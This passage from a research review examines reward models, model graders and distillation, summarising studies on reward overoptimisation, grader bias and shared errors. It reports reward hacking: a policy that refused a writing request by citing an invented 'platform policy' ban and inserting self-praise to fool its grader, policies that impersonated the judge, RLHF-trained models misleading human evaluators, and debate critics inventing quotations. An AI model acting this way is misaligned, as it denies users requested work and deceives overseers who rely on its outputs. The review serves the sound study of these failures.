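where $s_j$ is the answer's score on behaviour $j$ and $w_j$ is a weight chosen to reproduce the model's rankings. To score sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with fresh ones written after removing the user's opinion from the prompt.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight for sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. A policy trained on that reward would get a higher reward for changing its assessment to suit the user. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, so AI feedback doesn't always reward sycophancy. Because the 89 behaviours overlap, the positive weight also doesn't prove that Gemma ranked answers higher for flattery. Something else in the same answers could have raised their rank.

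Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it. Penalising sycophancy made all three trained models much less likely to rate a text differently depending on whether the user claimed to like it. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also began to make more stereotyped film recommendations. Policies trained on the weighted behaviours changed little, because that reward scored whether men and women were treated differently, but not which of them benefited.

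The optimisation of these policies was fairly weak. For each prompt, the model was trained to imitate the highest-reward answer from a fixed set, so training involved no search for new answers that would exploit the reward.

### Optimising against a stand-in for people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model gets stronger. The OpenAI researchers needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold standard" to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

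The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

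Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero, an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected gold score of

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the gold score and $\sigma_Z^2$ that of the noise. With equal variances, half of every point gained is real. That is disappointing, but the gold score still never goes down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

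Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline. Penalising KL divergence did no better than stopping training early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

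$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. A thousand relevant comparisons support a divergence of roughly 7, and about a million support twice that. A curve of this shape fitted their experiments very well, which used proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

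These labels came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which again served as the gold standard. The result is therefore about how well a proxy can recover the preferences of the judge that labeled its data. If that judge prefers confident false answers, more comparisons will help the policy learn to produce them.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation. Their gold model was trained on labels from InstructGPT's contractors, so any mistake it learned from them counted as correct. A policy that became more confidently wrong in ways the contractors liked would have raised both its proxy and gold scores.

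### When the gold judge is fooled too

A 2026 experiment showed how misleading a rising gold score can be. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to match its scores. Some were ordinary graders, which gave a score immediately. Others were reasoning graders, which first wrote out their thinking. The reasoning graders began by copying the gold judge's reasoning, then trained on a reward of

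$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the grader's. The researchers then used each grader to train policies that answered general requests.

| Grader that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha) | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Scores rose, then collapsed |
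| The same, given the gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Scores rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, without copying the gold judge's reasoning | 0.85 | Scores rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, after copying the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Very high scores |

All the policies eventually earned high scores from the graders that trained them. A grader's agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers did not reliably predict the results of training. The ordinary grader with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the gold judge gave low scores to the policies it trained.

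The policies in the last row only appear successful, as their answers show. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that make a person successful, one policy refused on the grounds that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had requested. The researchers read 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

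The gold judge gave these refusals high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. This small policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3.

Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have given the small grader the same flaws, so that both overrated the same answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but it fits the third row, where a grader that had learned only to match the scores produced policies that did not score highly with the gold judge.

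A collapse in a gold judge's scores can therefore show that a policy has exploited the grader, because it means the two judges now disagree about the policy's answers. High scores from both could mean that the answers are good or that both judges are making the same mistake. In this case, reading a few answers was enough to tell which.

### Do policies learn to mislead people?

Anyone could tell that an invented ban on writing text is a bad answer. More worryingly, training on human preferences may produce errors that people can't see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had human evaluators judge answers a model gave before and after training, without telling them which were which.

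In two of the settings, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. One setting used a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other used one trained on general chat preferences. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. In the third setting, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which was meant to imitate evaluators who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

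| Setting | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly any more accurate after training. In the programming task, evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its answers about stories. Its programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the full test set.

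In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. The reward models never received the story, so they could not check answers against it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of stories several thousand tokens long. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. In their reproduction of the original experiment, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

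They then reran the setting that used the general reward model, this time with a newer policy model that wrote out its reasoning, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to shortened stories and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They argue that the original experiment gave the policy almost no way to earn reward except by sounding convincing, and that few developers would train a model that way on purpose.

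Wen and colleagues have some good points. Their first author told the critics that people in an earlier study had also judged arguments without seeing the whole story, although Chandna and colleagues reply that those people had other help. In a control experiment, the policy earned reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and it misled people far less. If that run used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, missing information alone wasn't enough to make the policy so misleading, and the reward also contributed.

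The critics also reran only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. A policy that is right 72% of the time might still be unusually persuasive when it is wrong. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

The size of the effect in the story experiments now seems a poor guide to its size in ordinary training. The programming result has held up better, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the reward came from running tests, so the programming experiment is mainly evidence about tests that are too easy.

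The story experiments may still be relevant to judges who lack the information they need. Google's contract raters reported having to check answers in subjects they knew nothing about. A reward model fitted to such ratings has little correct information to learn from, even if it receives the whole prompt.

### Adding an opponent

One way to help a judge is to give it an opposing argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used the answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the model for matching them.

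In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

The baseline's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The run rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that run ($2.1/4.7$).

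The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline. Some of the stability might come from slower training, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. But slower training doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

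Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing very long ones, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have cut useful explanations. Even with a limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems, and it invented quotations from the solutions when the researchers weakened the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts, and they regard its lies as acceptable if they lead to better solutions. That seems reasonable as long as the solver can win by being right.

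When Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. A similar model could learn to recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty was apparently in persuading the judge of them. Mathematics may also suit debate unusually well, because a critic can point to a specific false step. On questions of taste or policy, a weak judge might find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely forceful one.

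### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A grader that gets a verdict right by relying on a superficial feature will probably fail when a policy learns to produce that feature. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, tried to detect such graders by comparing their reasons with people's. The researchers took comparisons that experts had explained in writing and used GPT-5 to break each explanation into separate points. Graders listed their own reasons, and another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the expert's points that the grader's list matches:

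$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of points the expert made about comparison $k$ and $S_k$ is the total score for the matches, with partial credit for near matches.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for an app called Tips and set a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same answer as the expert. o3 noted that the other answer broke the limit and never named the app, and its reasons matched three of the expert's four. o3-mini's reasons matched none of them. It praised the chosen answer for its emoji and for labeling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", apparently without counting the characters. A policy trained on o3-mini's judgments could learn to add the label without keeping to the limit.

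Of the 19 models, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored about 0.4 on rationale consistency. A grader could give a valid reason that the expert hadn't mentioned, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of their reasons were bad.

Training graders only to match people's verdicts lowered their rationale consistency, which is how well their reasons match an expert's. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching the expert's reasons, so a grader needed both to score well. This raised consistency from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy on two tests of graders by 3 and 7 points. Policies trained with the new grader also did 7% better on creative writing in Arena-Hard, but that gain is hard to interpret because the policy trained by Liu and colleagues scored nearly 90%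 on the same benchmark by refusing to write.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", although nothing in their results suggests that the graders were trying to deceive anyone. A grader's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so training it to list an expert's reasons could improve the list without changing how it decides. The expert's reasons are also the opinions of an earlier judge, but they are easier to check than a bare preference. For example, anyone can count the characters in an advertisement.

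## What does it prove when a model grader agrees with people?

A developer who wants a model grader to replace people usually first asks people to rate or compare a sample of answers, then has the grader judge the same answers. The developer measures how often the grader agrees with the people and how often the people agree with one another. If the two rates are close, the grader takes over and judges answers that no person has read.

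The best-known precedent is a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced a set of test conversations called MT-Bench. GPT-4 chose the same answer as people in about 80% of comparisons, roughly as often as two people agreed with each other. A grader that agrees with people this often has clearly learned something about what they prefer. It is harder to establish whether its verdicts are right and whether it will keep agreeing with people once it is in use.

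### What the headline figure leaves out

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders, including the leading models of early 2026. On MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, the graders chose the same answer as people 79–85% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, which was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every grader.

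The paper blames chance agreement for this gap, but chance can explain only part of it. A verdict on MT-Bench can be "first answer", "second answer" or "tie". If chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time, as Norman and colleagues assume, raw agreement of 85% becomes

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.78$$

which is far above the best grader's 0.51. Ties probably account for most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Under the same assumption about chance, a kappa of 0.51 means agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. The graders were apparently picking winners in many cases where people saw no difference, and "85% agreement" hides this. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always labeled as better, kappa was only about 10 points below raw agreement on average.

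The headline figure also depends on what people were asked. Norman and colleagues ran the same graders on MT-Bench, which records the answer people preferred, and on JudgeBench, a harder 350-item test that records which answer is objectively correct.

| Grader | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) | Raw agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 96% |
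| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7th) | 0.61 (9th) | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8th) | 0.31 (18th) | 67% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 87% |

Someone choosing a grader by how often it agrees with people's preferences would pick Llama 3.3 over MiniMax M2.7. But Llama 3.3 picked the correct answer on JudgeBench only 66% of the time, and guessing between the two answers would get 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, score nearly the same on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but very differently on JudgeBench.

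I wouldn't read much into the exact ranks on MT-Bench, because all 21 graders fall within 0.14 of one another, so small differences move a grader several places. Some of Llama's drop must also be due to JudgeBench's harder questions. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of several models, which may have lowered their scores most on the hard questions. Even so, a grader's agreement with people's preferences is evidently a poor guide to how well it recognises correct answers.

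A grader's agreement with itself proves even less than its agreement with people. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it judged the same MT-Bench comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. Norman and colleagues had set the graders' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so even a grader that strongly favored whichever answer came first would have given consistent verdicts when it judged the same comparison again.

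### Agreement with which people?

A grader's agreement with people also depends on who the people are. In Narayanan's study of 1,600 summaries, the grader tracked the experts' ratings fairly well but hardly tracked the crowdworkers' at all.

Careless crowdworkers don't seem to explain the gap, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were responding to something in common. The grader's ability doesn't explain it either. When Narayanan replaced a half-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader did.

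Researchers often correct such correlations for noise in the human ratings. If $r$ is the grader's correlation with a panel's average and $R$ is the reliability of that average, the corrected figure is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R}}$$

For ratings of the summaries' coherence, the reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises the grader's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64. Its correlation with the crowdworkers barely changes, from 0.030 to 0.033, because their average contains little noise to remove. The formula estimates how well the grader would match the panel's opinion without that noise, and it uses that opinion as the correct target regardless of what the ratings measure.

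Narayanan found a more useful check, which is to measure how much the ratings depend on which system wrote the summary. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Differences between the systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings did vary with the article being summarised. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from the crowdworkers about which system was best, however consistent they were.

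This check can rule out a panel, but it can't show that the experts were right. The experts also followed a different procedure, rating in two rounds and seeing one another's first scores before the second. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Narayanan's data can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the procedure.

In the study of human rights cases, the model graders agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than the three law students did, and their scores tracked the students' average only weakly. The students' alpha of 0.09 understates how closely they agreed, since their scores were within a point of one another 87% of the time. But nearly all those scores were near the top of a five-point scale, which left little variation for a grader to predict. The model graders weren't consistent on conciseness either, where their alpha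 was 0.08.

The same students and graders also marked whether each of four legal steps appeared in an analysis. The graders matched the students 96–98% of the time, but the students found about 98% of the steps present, so a grader that always answered "yes" would have done just as well. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* also found that graders and students ranked three prompts in the same order by the quality of the resulting analyses, so the graders may have been useful for comparing prompts even though they tracked individual analyses poorly.

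### Mistakes that graders share

When graders agree with one another more than with people, they could all have noticed something the people missed, or they could be making the same mistakes. To measure the overlap in models' mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a relative of Cohen's kappa called CAPA. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA asks how much they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

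$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With four options and two models that are each right 80% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 / 3$, or about 0.65. If the models agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42, compared with 0 for independent models.

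Goel and colleagues then had nine graders mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The 39 models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which gave the researchers each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was deserved, because models that resemble a good grader also tend to be accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

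The likely mechanism is simple. Without an answer key, a grader has to compare an answer with what it would have said itself. If the grader and the model both hold that a Python function returns zero on an empty list, the false answer gets the mark. (The adjustment used multiple-choice accuracy, which may not match accuracy on written answers exactly, so the remaining correlations could be somewhat too high or too low.)

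Choosing a grader from another company may not help much. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable. In 2025, Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of grader would make different mistakes. They compared three ordinary language models with Jev and Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five judged about 5,000 items from seven datasets with human ratings.

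The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven rating tasks, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the language models had made their usual errors independently of Jev's, about 50% of the verdicts would have repeated it. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 87% and 48%.

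Shared errors like these undermine one way to save money, letting a cheap grader decide the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a more expensive grader. This combination can be more accurate than the expensive grader alone only if the cheap one is right on some items that the expensive one gets wrong. When Jev decided first and any of the three language models served as backup, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single grader's, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human ratings to choose the cut-off.

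An "error" in this study means a score that differed from the human ratings, and some of those ratings were themselves doubtful. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The graders also tended to give lower scores than people did, possibly because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On a set of essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three language models did so in fewer than 5%. The study is strong evidence that model graders differ from human raters in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the graders are wrong when they differ.

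### Favouring related models

Models also resemble each other because developers train them on one another's output. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in their teacher. They then compared the students in pairs on two popular benchmarks, with each pair's teachers as graders.

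Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that grader $j$ awards to student $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average share that student $i$ gets from the two graders. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11} - A_1}{A_1} + \frac{W_{22} - A_2}{A_2}\right)$$

If each grader awards its own student 60% of the comparisons and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. Unbiased graders of equal skill would score about zero.

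With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Scores were similar for a larger student from the Qwen family. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't rule out bias, because the score measures only how far the two graders differ. It would also be close to zero if both graders were biased toward the same student.

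The favouritism weakened as the relationship became more distant. These scores are for the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relation of the grader to the model that wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo grading a student of GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo grading a student of GPT-4o | 2.8% |

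The training method also affected the score, which fell to 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from text the teacher had written.

The graders didn't seem to recognise their students, doing about as well as guessing, or worse, when asked to identify them. But a small text classifier could tell, 82% of the time, which of the three students had written an answer, so each teacher had left recognisable traces. Style appears to be one of them. After Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, though they had to use a newer Gemini grader for this test.

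These experiments don't show which grader was closer to the truth, since the main comparisons had no human labels. A smaller test did have them. In it, GPT-4 graded answers from several models, including "students" trained on its output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Its mistakes favoured the students: its error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other model's answer than when they preferred the student's. These models are old now, but developers still commonly use a grader to score its own students. A developer might find that a grader agrees well with people on answers from unrelated models, then use it to score a student trained on the grader's writing. The check would have left out the answers on which the grader was most biased.

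Graders may also score their own answers too favourably. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would recognise that something was missing. As the only grader, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three graders put the figure at 30%, close to the highest. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. After adjusting for that, it still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample this small.

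### When the graded model changes

A developer usually validates a grader on one version of a model and then uses it on later versions. Suppose an old coding agent and a new one each fix half of the bugs they are given. The grader accepts 90% of working fixes from both, but it accepts 40% of the old agent's failed fixes and 60% of the new agent's, because the new agent's look more plausible. The measured success rate rises from 65% for the old agent to 75% for the new one, even though the grader hasn't changed and both agents fix the same share of bugs.

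Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 35 versions of a coding agent, most differing in their underlying model, on 250 software problems. Li ran each project's tests to see which fixes worked. Three graders read the fixes without seeing the test results. For a typical version, two of the graders each accepted about 66% of the failed fixes, and the third accepted 40%. A single grader's rate could range from under 10% to 95% depending on the version.

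The graders were more likely to accept failed fixes from better agents. Among failed fixes for the same problem, they accepted those from the more successful half of the versions 21–26 points more often than those from the less successful half. A later test on eight versions of another coding agent found the same pattern. A stronger model's mistakes may plausibly look more like correct work, but the study doesn't prove that this is the cause. The tests may also have wrongly rejected some good fixes. If stronger agents produce more of those, the true effect is smaller.

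The graders ranked the 35 versions in roughly the same order as the tests did, but they were less dependable for deciding whether an upgrade had helped. Li picked 20 pairs of successive versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three graders. In eight of these, the grader's scores showed a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but its scores from two graders rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. In no comparison did the grader's scores show a clear improvement where the tests showed a clear decline, or the reverse.

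Correcting the new version's score with the grader's error rates measured on the old version increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. In the invented example, this correction would turn the false gain of 10 points into one of 20, because it assumes the grader still accepts only 40% of failures.

Developers sometimes check for drift by having the grader periodically re-score a fixed set of labeled answers. This can reveal that the grader has changed, for instance after its supplier updates it. The old answers can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes only on answers from a new version of the model being graded, so developers have to label some of those too.

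### When a grader does as well as an expert

Graders do sometimes match people as closely as people match each other. Rao and Callison-Burch could make this comparison on six rating tasks, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On four of them, the average grader agreed with the combined human label better than a single rater agreed with the other raters. On one set of whole dialogues, for example, the figures were 0.35 and 0.29. On the learners' essays the graders did far worse than people, at 0.18 and 0.50. (The comparison slightly favours the graders, because the label they were matching averaged one more rating than the label for each rater.)

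Where people disagree a lot, their level of agreement is easy for a grader to match. A grader that beats a human agreement figure of 0.29 may be a reasonable replacement for one rater, but neither the grader nor that rater predicts the other raters very well.

A grader can also reach a respectable agreement rate without reading the answers. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, the graders matched the human label 65–72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched it 68% of the time. On another dataset, always giving the same score matched 60% of labels, more than Jev or any of the three language models did. A developer who tries such a rule first will know how much of a grader's agreement the rule can't explain.

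In Afrasyab's medical study, two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.47. The grader, Grok 4.3, agreed with one clinician at 0.55 and with the other at 0.45. By the usual standard it did as well as a clinician, but with only 50 replies, the 0.55 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.77.

A result like this supports using Grok in place of one of the clinicians, on similar replies, when the developer would have accepted one clinician's opinion. That is useful because clinicians are expensive, but the result doesn't support using Grok in place of a panel. Suppose experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, while a grader is also right 80% of the time but always fails on the same kind of answer. The grader agrees with any one expert on 68% of answers, as often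 as two experts agree with each other. A majority vote of five experts would be right 94% of the time, while a majority vote of five grader runs would still be right 80% of the time. A model trained on the grader's verdicts could also learn to produce the kind of answer the grader gets wrong.

The match between Grok and the clinicians also hid a difference in strictness. One clinician approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%, while Grok approved 66% and the other three graders between 72% and 84%. All four graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. This might not matter much for comparing models, but a developer measuring how often a model gives unsafe advice would get a more reassuring answer from the graders than from that clinician.

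Using several graders had limited benefit. All four approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the more lenient clinician rejected 16% of those 31, and the stricter one rejected 26%.

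## Does distillation pass on the teacher's mistakes?

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher's outputs, including the wrong ones. Many developers also train the student on the true labels. When a label conflicts with the teacher's output, what the student learns depends on how much weight the developer gives each.

### How a teacher can outvote the correct label

The standard loss is

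$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the student's set of probabilities, $q$ is the teacher's, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The term $H(y,p)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class, and the KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The mixing weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the loss that comes from the teacher.

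Both models compute their probabilities from raw scores called logits. Developers often divide the logits by a "temperature" first, which makes the probabilities more even when the temperature is above 1. At temperature 1, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025, revised 2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the slope of the loss for each of the student's logits $z_k$, which simplifies to

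$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \big[(1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\, q_k\big]$$

The bracket is a blend of the true label and the teacher's probability. Training moves the student's probability for each class toward this blend, so the loss is lowest when the two match.

Suppose the question is whether a Python function works on an empty list. The teacher gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. With a teacher weight of 0.5, the blended target for the right answer is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, against 0.45 for the wrong one. A student that fits this target gets the question right, though without much confidence. With a weight of 0.7, the target is 0.37 for the right answer and 0.63 for the wrong one, so a student that fits it repeats the teacher's mistake. This happens at any weight above about 0.56.

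With two classes, the student learns to prefer the teacher's wrong answer when the teacher's weight $\alpha$ is above $1/(2c)$, where $c$ is the probability the teacher gives to that answer. If the teacher is only 60% sure of its mistake, $\alpha$ must be above 0.83. When a student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, $\alpha$ is in effect 1, because there are no true labels to offset the teacher's mistakes.

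If the teacher has memorised the training labels, $q$ and $y$ are almost identical, so their blend is close to the true label whatever the weight. The teacher may still make many mistakes on new items, but the student sees few of those mistakes in training.

### How often students copy errors

A student and its teacher would share some errors even without distillation, because some items are hard for all models. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore compared distilled students with two controls. The first learned only from the true labels, with the same starting weights as the teacher but the training examples in a different order. The second was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. In the main experiments, the distilled student also had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so it had the capacity to copy the teacher perfectly.

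They split the test items by whether the teacher was right, then measured how much more often the student agreed with the teacher than the best control did in each group. One of the largest effects came from a small language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 percentage points, and with its right predictions by just over 2.

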